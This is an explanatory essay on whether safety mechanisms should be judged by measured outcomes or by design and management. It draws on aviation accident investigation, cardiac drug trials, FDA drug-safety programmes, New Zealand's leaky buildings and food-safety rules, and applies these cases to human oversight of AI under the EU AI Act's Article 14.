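# Judging Safety Mechanisms by Their Results: Aviation, Medicine and Other High-Risk Industries, and Human Oversight of AI

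## What it means to judge a safeguard by its results

A safeguard is any device, rule or human task that people put in place to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler, the checklist that a surgical team reads aloud before an operation, and the law that requires a pipeline company to look for corrosion. People usually adopt a safeguard because they have a reason to expect it to work. The valve opens above a certain pressure, for example, and two pharmacists ought to miss fewer mistakes than one. Judging a safeguard by its results means checking that expectation against its realised outcomes, which are the deaths, injuries, wrong decisions and other events that followed once it was in use.

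Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other high-risk industries have made some progress towards judging safeguards by their measured results, and people in them have argued for decades about how far this approach can go. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence too, because laws and company policies often name a person as the safeguard.

### One reviewer, four questions

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. In a simple case, a person reviews the system's readings of medical scans or decisions on benefit claims before anyone acts on them, and can accept or overturn each one.

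Somebody who wants to know whether the review works could be asking any of four things:

- What did the organisation intend the review to do?
- Did the reviewer carry it out?
- How many of the system's errors did the reviewer catch?
- Did harm fall?

A policy document shows what was intended. Logs can show whether the reviewer did the work, and a record of sign-off on 98% of outputs, for instance, is a process measure. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. The net effect is whether harm fell, which is judged by comparing the harm with the safeguard, including any it causes, to the harm without it.

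A safeguard can do well on one question and badly on the next. A policy can exist without anyone reading it, and a reviewer can approve ten thousand decisions without checking them and still leave a complete log. Less obviously, a reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still make matters worse, so the arithmetic is worth doing.

Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The reviewer catches 150 of the wrong outputs, or 75%, but also mistakenly overturns 196 of the 9,800 correct ones, or 2%.

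| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors that remain | 200 | 50 |
| Right outputs that the reviewer made wrong | 0 | 196 |
| Total wrong | 200 | 246 |

Errors have risen by almost a quarter. There are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so overturning a small share of the right ones adds more errors than catching most of the wrong ones removes. Even a reviewer who caught all 200 errors would only bring the total down to 196 if they still overturned 2% of the right outputs.

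The general condition is short. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review lowers the number of errors only if

*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

With *c* at 75% and *f* at 2%, this holds only when more than about 2.6% of the system's outputs are wrong. If the same reviewer checks a worse system, one that errs 10% of the time, 1,000 errors fall to 430. So a reviewer who is a good safeguard for one system can be a bad safeguard for a more accurate one, even if the reviewer's skill never changes. An organisation that measured its reviewers on last year's system would have to measure them again after installing a better one.

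The example assumes that every wrong overturn replaces a correct output with a wrong one, and that every catch leads to a proper correction. Real overturns are often less final. A reviewer might send a case back for a second look and get the same correct answer. If fewer than about 77% of the 196 wrong overturns did damage, the review would do more good than harm.

The table counts errors without weighing the harm each one does. Suppose the system's 200 errors are all missed tumours, the 196 errors the reviewer adds are all needless follow-up scans, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless scan. Review then increases the number of errors but reduces the harm, from the equivalent of 2,000 needless scans to 696. To judge the net effect, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

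In an experiment with AI reviewers, catching more errors did not lead to more improvement. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examined arrangements in which one language model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises whatever the reviewer rejects. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected errors at the highest rate, but accuracy did not improve significantly. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer.

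Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, and what happened to them is relevant to the assumption in the worked example. In 15 cases the answering model returned the same answer, and in the other 3 it switched to a wrong one. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, accuracy would have ended up lower than with no review. Eighteen cases is a small sample, but the reviewer looked fairly harmless here mainly because the answering model usually kept its correct answer after a wrong rejection.

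Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, draw on signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. They separate an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given some evidence of one. A manager who tells reviewers to be stricter will probably raise both the catch rate and the number of wrong overturns, without making anybody better at telling correct outputs from errors. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer can tell the two apart.

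Some recent definitions of human oversight judge its effectiveness by the last of the four questions, whether harm fell. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and warns that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Its most demanding standard is synergy, where the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. The reviewer in the example fails that standard despite making 150 catches. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise considers oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". It lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that combined human and machine systems simply work better.

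### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine faced this problem long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the surgeon Ernest Codman wanted hospitals to measure what became of their patients, which he called end results. Most health researchers still use the vocabulary of a later physician, Avedis Donabedian. His 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted in *The Milbank Quarterly* in 2005) divided what can be assessed into structure, process and outcome.

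Structure is the setting: facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, and how the institution organises and pays for its work. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor ordered the appropriate tests and had grounds for the diagnosis. Outcome is whether the patient survived, recovered and regained function.

Information about structure is concrete and fairly easy to get, but it helps only if good settings lead to good care, and Donabedian thought that link was often not well established. Judgements of process are "less stable and less final" than measurements of outcome, but they bear directly on whether doctors are practising medicine properly, which is sometimes what the assessor wants to know.

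Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but wrote more about their limits than their merits. Many things besides medical care affect whether a patient recovers, so a comparison has to hold them constant. Some outcomes take decades to appear, by which time the hospital has changed. A bad outcome does not show where the fault lay. The choice of outcome can also be wrong. Surgeons considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in a given position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

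Human review of AI fits this scheme fairly well. Structure covers the reviewer's training, the time available and the button that stops the system. Process covers whether the reviewer did the reviewing, and the outcome is harm to the people affected. The catch rate is harder to classify because it falls between process and outcome. Donabedian's paper describes an unbroken chain in which means lead to intermediate ends, which are themselves means to further ends. Catching an error is an intermediate end, since it is the goal of the reviewer's task but only a means to reducing harm. Donabedian grouped such ends with process, which implies that they too need checking against outcomes.

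Donabedian's scheme has lasted, though perhaps in a cruder form than he intended. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of his paper, Berwick and Fox (2016) write that structure, process and outcome are still central to measuring quality, but complain that interpreters often oversimplify the scheme. Donald Berwick, who co-founded the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, had earlier argued against Codman's focus on end results alone. Berwick wanted people to study how structure, process and outcome interact, partly because a hospital has to know who was responsible for a decision before it can improve that decision.

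### Rules about means and rules about ends

Donabedian was writing for people who assess care. Regulators face a related choice when they decide what a safety rule should make compulsory. The US agency that regulates pipelines asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, to compare "prescriptive" rules with "performance-based" ones. The resulting study, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), concluded that the two labels were confusing the discussion, and it sorted rules differently.

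Its scheme classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require a means (an action the firm must take) or an end (a result it must achieve or avoid). A rule can also apply at the micro level, to one contributor to the problem, or at the macro level, to the problem as a whole. The examples below come from the study's chapter on the scheme, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

| | Means | Ends |
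|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Macro | Establish and run a safety management programme | Avoid a transportation accident |

People use "performance-based" for rules in two boxes of this table. It often refers to micro-ends rules, such as a limit on emissions, which require a firm to reach a stated level of performance. But regulators also apply it to macro-means rules, usually called management-based regulation, which require a firm to analyse and manage its own risks. The pipeline agency described its own macro-means rules as performance-based, although they require no particular level of performance. A company has to set up, document and revise a programme, and it can comply even as its accident rate goes up.

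The National Academies suggest that people confuse the two types of rule because both give firms flexibility. A firm under an emissions limit may choose its own technology, and a firm under a management rule may design its own programme, so the two feel alike to those who must comply. The difference matters a great deal for judging results, because only the emissions limit sets a figure that an inspector can compare with what happened. The committee found that claims about the merits of each type were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. It did not conclude that ends-based rules are better.

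### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider must build them into the system or identify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

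Article 14 then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
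- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this extra requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The only quantity the Article sets is a number of people. It sets no catch rate, no ceiling on wrong overturns and no required fall in harm. Like the Article, the rule on evacuating a building concerns a capability, but it includes a time limit, so an inspector with a stopwatch can find that a building has failed.

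The word "effectively" does matter. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring more than a human presence, but concedes that a threshold is hard to specify when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Such standards may still come. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish its work. A provider that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

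### The disagreement

One view is that the law should require a numerical measure of a safeguard's effect, or at least that nobody should rely on a safeguard until someone has measured what it does. The reviewer in the example had a sensible purpose, did the work and caught three in four errors, so anyone who checked only those things would have approved a procedure that added 46 errors.

The opposing view is that some harms are too rare for results to show whether a safeguard works. A plant that has gone thirty years without an explosion may be well run or may have been lucky, and its record will look the same either way. The National Academies acknowledge that rules on safety management presume that steady attention to risk should make catastrophes less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". Because waiting for results would mean waiting for a disaster, a regulator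 who takes this view has to judge the safeguard's design, the competence of the people who manage it, and the argument that it will work.

Nearly everyone on both sides thinks outcomes matter. They disagree about what to trust when outcomes are scarce, late or easy to manipulate, and about whether more plentiful measures, such as catch rates or counts of near misses, can replace them. In human oversight of AI, the number of cases to judge by depends on the job. An auditor can check thousands of decisions by a reviewer of benefit claims, but a person whose job is to stop an AI system from doing something catastrophic may go a whole career without a single case to count.

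## The case for judging safeguards by measured results

### Codman's end results

Ernest Codman thought it was common sense that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, but the idea made him notorious. If the treatment had failed, he thought the hospital should ask why and use the answer to prevent the next failure.

Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, describes the system that Codman built on this idea. Each patient had a card recording the symptoms, diagnosis, treatment plan, any complications, and the result each year until it was clear. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would go through the poor results, look for the reasons and act on them. Codman drew up a list of possible reasons, from a surgeon's lack of skill or judgement to a disease that nobody could have cured.

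Codman complained that hospital managers were content to know that treatment had taken place. He believed the public would be surprised to learn how little anyone checked the results, because people "suppose that of course somebody is looking into this important matter". Much of the modern case for measuring safeguards starts from the same suspicion that results go largely unchecked.

His colleagues in Boston reacted badly. In 1914 Codman resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital in protest at its practice of promoting surgeons by seniority. The day he heard that the hospital had accepted his resignation, he applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than other surgeons' patients. The next year, at a medical meeting, he unveiled a cartoon that showed the residents of a wealthy district as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's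 doctors, while the hospital's trustees wondered whether to admit that the operations were unnecessary. Some of the audience walked out. Codman lost friends, the chair of the local medical society, his teaching post at Harvard and part of his income. Neuhauser (1990), in *Ernest Amory Codman, M.D., and End Results of Medical Care*, writes that his contemporaries scorned his efforts, though Donabedian thought some of his actions needlessly provocative.

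Codman applied the system to himself. He published an account of all 141 deaths under his care in fifteen years at Massachusetts General, and of 337 cases at the small hospital he had opened in 1911. He also listed the conditions he would no longer treat, because his records showed that he treated them badly.

The idea survived the quarrel in an altered form. The American College of Surgeons' *Ernest A. Codman, MD, FACS, 1869-1940* calls it the basis of the College's programme to standardise hospitals, which led to the body that now accredits most American hospitals. But the College's early standards covered things like having a laboratory and an X-ray department, which Donabedian would have classed as structure. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Century Old QI Lessons*, about 12% of almost 700 hospitals met the standards at the first review, and the results were burned in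 the basement of a New York hotel.

Donabedian found that Codman never reported a result without also judging whether better care could have improved it, so Donald Berwick's complaint that Codman looked at end results alone seems a little unfair. Codman used bad outcomes to choose which cases to examine, then used clinical judgement to work out what had gone wrong. A more serious weakness is that he did not adjust his figures for how ill his patients were. His claim to have had better results than his colleagues was therefore hard to test, because their patients may have been sicker.

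### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A randomised trial deals with that weakness. If chance decides who gets a treatment, the two groups should be about equally ill at the start, so a large difference in results is probably due to the treatment. The trial people most often cite in favour of measuring results tested a safeguard for heart attack survivors.

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent deaths. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that doctors often prescribed such drugs for this purpose. These doctors were using the number of extra beats as a surrogate measure,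 a quantity that people measure in place of the harm itself because they think it predicts the harm.

According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with a plan to randomise 4,400 patients. Each patient first took a drug openly so the researchers could check whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main part of the trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they had been given.

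In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final number of deaths on those two drugs, after an average of ten months, by cause:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
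| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives survival at one year as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The researchers kept comparing the third drug, moricizine, with placebo until August 1991, when they also stopped that part of the trial early because of excess deaths.

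The drugs had succeeded by the surrogate measure. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so an inspector who checked whether the drugs did what doctors prescribed them to do would have passed all the drugs.

Watching the patients closely would not have helped much either. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with twenty such patients would have expected to lose one or two if they took the drugs and perhaps one if they did not, and nobody can spot a doubled death rate from so few deaths. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths even after counting them, so a more careful review of the original reasoning would probably not have found the flaw. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the interim results especially surprising because the patients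 had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance.

This is one case, remembered because it went so badly, so we can't infer from it how often plausible safeguards do harm. It does show that a safeguard can do harm even when it has a sensible mechanism, good results on a surrogate and the support of experienced practitioners. The trial also had advantages that most safety work lacks. The researchers could assign the safeguard at random, and deaths were common, with 89 in ten months among about 1,500 people.

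### Accident investigation by a separate body

An airline regulator can hardly test a safeguard by making half of all passengers fly without it. Aviation has instead learned mostly from accidents, and one of its oldest institutions exists so that someone other than the people who wrote the rules decides whether the rules failed.

In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces safety rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Congress made the board fully independent in the mid-1970s. A regulator's own rules and inspections may contribute to a crash, and an agency that investigates itself has a reason to overlook their role.

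Investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders, work out the sequence of events and report on the probable cause. The board then sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, such as the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer. It cannot compel anyone to follow them, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any recommendation sent to the department, and the board publishes whether it considers the response acceptable. A recommendation stays open until the board closes it, so the public can see when a regulator has not acted.

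Ground-proximity warning shows how this can work. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft was working and the pilots were in control, but they had lost track of where they were. Aviation specialists call this controlled flight into terrain. The jet carried a type of warning device that the FAA had required since the 1970s. It measured the jet's height above the ground directly below and how fast that height was shrinking. Because the device could not detect terrain ahead, it gave little notice of a steep slope, and at Cali it sounded only about twelve seconds before impact.

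A newer version compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it could warn of a mountain ahead. In 1996 the board recommended that the FAA examine whether the newer device was effective and, if so, require it. This was a stricter standard than doctors had applied to the heart drugs. The FAA issued a rule in 2000 and gave airlines until 2005 to comply.

When the board closes a recommendation, it records only that somebody acted, which is a process measure. Finding out whether the action prevented any crashes requires data from later flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a step towards combining the two kinds of information, an agreement that lets the board and the industry's safety-data programme work together after an accident in the United States involving a US airline. Paul Morell of US Airways, who co-chaired the programme's board,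 expected the findings to help the industry develop effective measures.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Investigators study accidents one at a time, but regulators must also decide which hazards to address first. A National Academies report on managing aircraft safety argued that the safety management process lacked a widely accepted way to analyze risk when allocating resources. It also said that a credible process must measure the effect of corrective action, partly because airlines will doubt the value of measures that disrupt their work.

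The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group of US agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, tried to supply both. It began in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. After those accidents, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the team's work, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team first built a baseline from accidents between 1987 and 1996 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. It assigned each accident to one type and started with the three types that had killed the most people: controlled flight into terrain, accidents on approach and landing, and loss of control in flight.

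For each type, one group of experts looked for possible measures. The group on controlled flight into terrain studied ten well-documented crashes, set out the chain of events in each, and identified what people had done wrong or failed to do. It proposed 106 measures and scored each on how effective it would probably be. A second group assessed whether each was feasible, considering money, technology, timing, regulation, operations and public acceptance. This left eight projects. The measures the team adopted included the newer ground-proximity warning. The groups on approach and landing and on loss of control started with 192 and 292 measures, and also ended with a handful of broad projects.

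A permanent group then estimated what the projects had achieved by scoring the severity of every accident in the data and judging how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. As a simplified example, suppose two past crashes killed everyone aboard and a third killed half, for a total of 2.5 units of risk. If the experts judge that a measure would have had an 80% chance of preventing the first crash, a 50% chance of preventing the second and no chance of preventing the third, the measure removes 1.3 units, or 52% of the risk. If only half the fleet has the measure so far, the estimated reduction is 26%.

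Using this kind of calculation, the team estimated that risk had fallen 73% by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year. It put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings at more than $670 million a year.

The team's 73% is an estimate, not a count of crashes. It combines accident data and installation records with expert judgement about what would have happened in past accidents. The experts could have produced the same figure even if the accident rate had stayed flat. The estimate is useful for choosing between projects, which was its first purpose, but as evidence that the projects worked, it is closer to a well-organised prediction than to a measured result.

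### How much of the fall in accidents can the measures explain?

The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to a review of aviation's lessons for road safety by NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety agency. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over twenty years.

Neither figure isolates the team's contribution. NHTSA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and the FAA also lists several of its own programmes. Aircraft were becoming more reliable and navigation more precise independently of the team's work.

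The number of fatal accidents was also probably falling before the team began its work. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, an average of 8.5 a year, but the average for 1994 to 1996 was only 6. The number of deaths may have fallen for a different reason. The team formed just after an unusual cluster of deadly crashes, and deaths tend to fall after such a cluster whatever anyone does.

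The hardest problem is separating the effect of one safety measure from that of another. GAO's auditors concluded that fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a particular safety measure works, because a type of accident may not happen for several years even though its cause remains. They also found that, of the five teams in the government's wider safety programme that had begun to put safety measures into practice, only one had another adequate way to judge their effect. A team working on weather accidents in small aircraft had split its plans into 49 parts, and only one part had a specific, quantified measure of performance. For a course that would teach staff to give pilots better weather briefings, the target was to train all the staff by 2002. Meeting that target would show that the staff had taken the course, but not whether their briefings had improved.

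The exception was the team on uncontained engine failure, in which broken parts burst out through the engine's casing. Such failures had caused two fatal accidents in ten years. At that rate, there was about a one in seven chance of a decade without any, by luck alone. The team therefore counted precursors, which are events that share an accident's causes but don't become accidents. Serious uncontained failures happened about 1.5 times a year, and the team aimed to halve that rate. It also counted the cracks that inspectors found in engine disks, since cracked disks were the main cause. Even so, GAO expected that two to five years might pass before anyone could judge the new inspections.

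Turbulence injures people far more often than it kills them, so there were more events to count. The team's turbulence projects started in 2003, and Matthews wrote in 2007 that they appeared to have reduced turbulence accidents. His evidence was a series of yearly rates with no comparison group, which can hardly support a stronger claim.

The evidence that ground-proximity warning saves lives is stronger than the evidence for most safeguards. The device is designed to prevent one type of accident, controlled flight into terrain, and is easy to test in a simulator or on a test flight. No US airline lost a passenger jet in this way between the Cali crash and the end of 2022. But satellite navigation, better approach procedures and new training arrived in the same years and reduced the same risk. The risk had also not disappeared. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk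 Pareto* (2023) still ranks controlled flight into terrain third among fourteen types of accident, though the ranking is based on each type's share of the remaining risk and does not show how far the number of such crashes fell. The device very likely saved lives, but no estimate of how many is very reliable.

Ranking hazards by past accidents can also mislead because, as GAO noted in 2000, past accidents may not predict future ones. The ranking for 2000 to 2022 does not list mid-air collisions, but one near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The team had nonetheless set up a group in the 2000s whose work included mid-air collisions.

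Supporters of measurement can accept most of this. The accident record is fairly good evidence that the safeguards work as a package but poor evidence for each one individually, so it is harder to defend a confident figure for how much of the improvement any one of them caused. GAO proposed addressing this with more measurement, using events that happen often enough to count.

### Evaluating drug safety programmes

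Drug regulators have gone further in one respect, because the law requires them to find out whether their safeguards work. Some useful drugs are so dangerous that regulators approve them only with extra precautions. A pharmacist might have to see a blood test result before dispensing such a drug, or a doctor might have to pass a course before prescribing it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) calls these precautions risk minimisation measures and defines them by their aim, which is to make harmful reactions rarer or less severe. Companies, national regulators and the agency all have a legal duty to monitor the outcomes. The guideline covers evaluation at three levels: whether people received and understood the information, whether they changed their behaviour, and whether patients' health improved. It also tells companies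 to start planning the evaluation while they are developing the drug, when it should still be possible to collect figures for a later comparison.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require similar programmes since 2008. The manufacturer runs the programme and must normally report on it after 18 months, three years and seven years. The FDA reviews each report and decides whether the programme is meeting its goals.

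*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the US health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General, examined how well this worked in 49 programmes that had reached the review stage. The FDA calls these programmes REMS, short for risk evaluation and mitigation strategies.

| The FDA's conclusion | All programmes | Programmes for the riskiest drugs |
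|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 7 | 1 |
| Did not meet all goals | 21 | 8 |
| Could not tell | 17 | 8 |
| Gave no conclusion | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 19 |

Almost half of the manufacturers' reports lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the FDA had no power to punish manufacturers for leaving it out. Forty of the 49 reports relied on surveys of what patients or doctors knew, some with samples too small to support a conclusion. Where the inspectors could compare two successive reviews, 19 of the 22 problems found in the earlier one remained in the later one. The law also required the FDA to evaluate at least one of the strictest programmes every year. In four years it had completed one evaluation, of the programme for an acne drug that can cause birth defects, and it lacked figures on how people had used the drug before the programme began.

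Even the seven successes may not have reduced harm. Many of the programmes aimed to inform people of a risk, and a programme can do that without preventing any injuries. Knowledge of a risk is a surrogate measure, as the extra heartbeats were, so somebody still has to check whether better-informed patients come to less harm.

The inspectors later found a similar problem with opioid painkillers. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* reports that doctors were prescribing fewer opioids, but that poor data made it hard for the FDA to tell whether its two opioid programmes had worked. As with air accidents, the trend was in the right direction, but nobody could say how much the safeguards had contributed to it.

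Opponents of outcome-based regulation could fairly cite this case. The statute required measurement and the agency had scientists and a budget, but after four years it still had no conclusion on 21 of the 49 programmes. Supporters would answer that the failure became known only because the law set a standard that inspectors could check, and that all 49 programmes would have passed if the law had required only that they exist.

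Measurement can also lead a regulator to remove a safeguard. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. The FDA's programme required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and pharmacies could dispense the drug only if the patient's blood counts had been sent to a central system. The FDA (2025) reviewed twenty years of data on the drug's use, blood monitoring and the loss of white blood cells, and ended the programme in June 2025.

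The agency still tells doctors to test patients' blood, but it decided that doctors now understood the risk well enough to manage it without compulsory enrolment and reporting. It had also heard from patients and carers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. Going without it is a serious harm for somebody with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped, and any measure of the safeguard's net effect should include that harm.

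The decision still rests partly on a prediction, because the FDA's data came from years when the programme was in force and could not directly show what doctors would do without it. If testing becomes less common and more patients die of infections, the agency will have been wrong. It can check by comparing new figures with those from the previous two decades.

### An outcome-based definition for human oversight of AI

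Supporters of measurement have begun to argue that human oversight of AI should also be judged by its results. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by the reduction in harm, a definition that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Oversight with trained staff, a written procedure and a stop button could satisfy every other part of the definition and still be ineffective if it did not reduce harm.

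Handover, error detection and synergy are three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone.

A measured catch rate mainly shows how well reviewers detect errors. This is useful to an organisation, but the rate is only a surrogate for harm, as extra heartbeats were for death. The reviewer who caught 75% of the system's errors still increased the total number of errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, leading everyone else to believe a human is in control. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, had raised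 a similar concern after surveying government policies that require human oversight.

To apply Gaube and colleagues' definition, an organisation needs figures for the same system working without the overseer. In one of their examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The hospital would count missed bleeds, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment with and without the audit. Counting only missed bleeds would not be enough, because an auditor can reduce them by sending more healthy people for treatment.

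## The case for judging safeguards by design, management and argument

Measuring a safeguard's net effect usually means waiting for someone to be harmed. In the trial of heart drugs, it took about 37 extra deaths to find out that the drugs were dangerous. The trial probably saved lives overall, because doctors were already prescribing these drugs outside it. But nobody would want to find out this way whether a chemical plant's safeguards can prevent an explosion.

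Results also come too late for many decisions regulators make. An official deciding whether a new oil platform can start production has no accident record to consult, and must judge the design, the people who will run it and their reasons for thinking it safe. A bad result also seldom shows what to change. The drug researchers could count the extra deaths but not explain them. An official who knew only that a plant had exploded would not know whether to replace a valve, retrain the night shift or rewrite the maintenance schedule. Accident investigators answer such questions by examining how people designed and ran the plant, and it seems reasonable to examine the same things before an accident.

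### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A rule that specifies only the result can go wrong for years before anyone notices. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced a more prescriptive system with broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose how to meet them. May (2004) explains in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that owners could have a building certified by the local council or by a private certifier, and councils had to accept the private certificates. The Act did not specify inspections during construction.

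Builders began using cheaper methods, including new kinds of cladding and synthetic stucco, and water got into the walls. The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002, when the *New Zealand Herald* began a long series of articles about it. Nobody knew how many buildings leaked, though some reports put the number of homes as high as 18,000. Several large building firms went into receivership, insurers stopped covering certifiers, and owners sued their councils.

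A newly finished wall that will leak can look just like one that won't. Certifiers therefore had to predict how the wall would perform, but neither they nor the councils knew how to do this for unfamiliar cladding. Developers could also choose where to build and who would certify the work, which rewarded the councils and certifiers that asked the fewest questions.

May does not think the performance-based code caused the leaks. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes. But Vancouver suspended the use of the cladding until the code was up to date, and Americans sued the manufacturers and revised their model code. May judges that New Zealand's buildings would probably have leaked under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. The official inquiries also supported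 keeping the performance-based approach. The case better supports a narrower point, that a rule about results works only if somebody can check the results in time, and that the regulator has to inspect something else where nobody can.

### Regulating how a company plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when a regulator should inspect a company's planning. It divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, which include harms such as pollution as well as goods. A rule that requires a certain technology applies to the acting stage, a performance standard applies to the outputs, and management-based regulation applies to the planning.

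If a government can measure the harm cheaply, a performance standard should work well. If companies are much alike and their technology is stable, the government can work out one good method and require everyone to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, as in food processing. Plants differ widely, and each company knows its own plant better than any inspector could. Inspectors also can't see or smell most bacteria, and perishable food may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

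Under the rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued for meat and poultry in 1996, a company must draw a flow chart of its process and list what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then identifies the critical control points, which are the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For a company that cooks chicken, cooking might be one of these steps. For each point, the company sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how often staff will check it and what they will do if a batch falls short. After a failure, it must find the cause and keep the affected food off the market. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, but the company chooses the limits.

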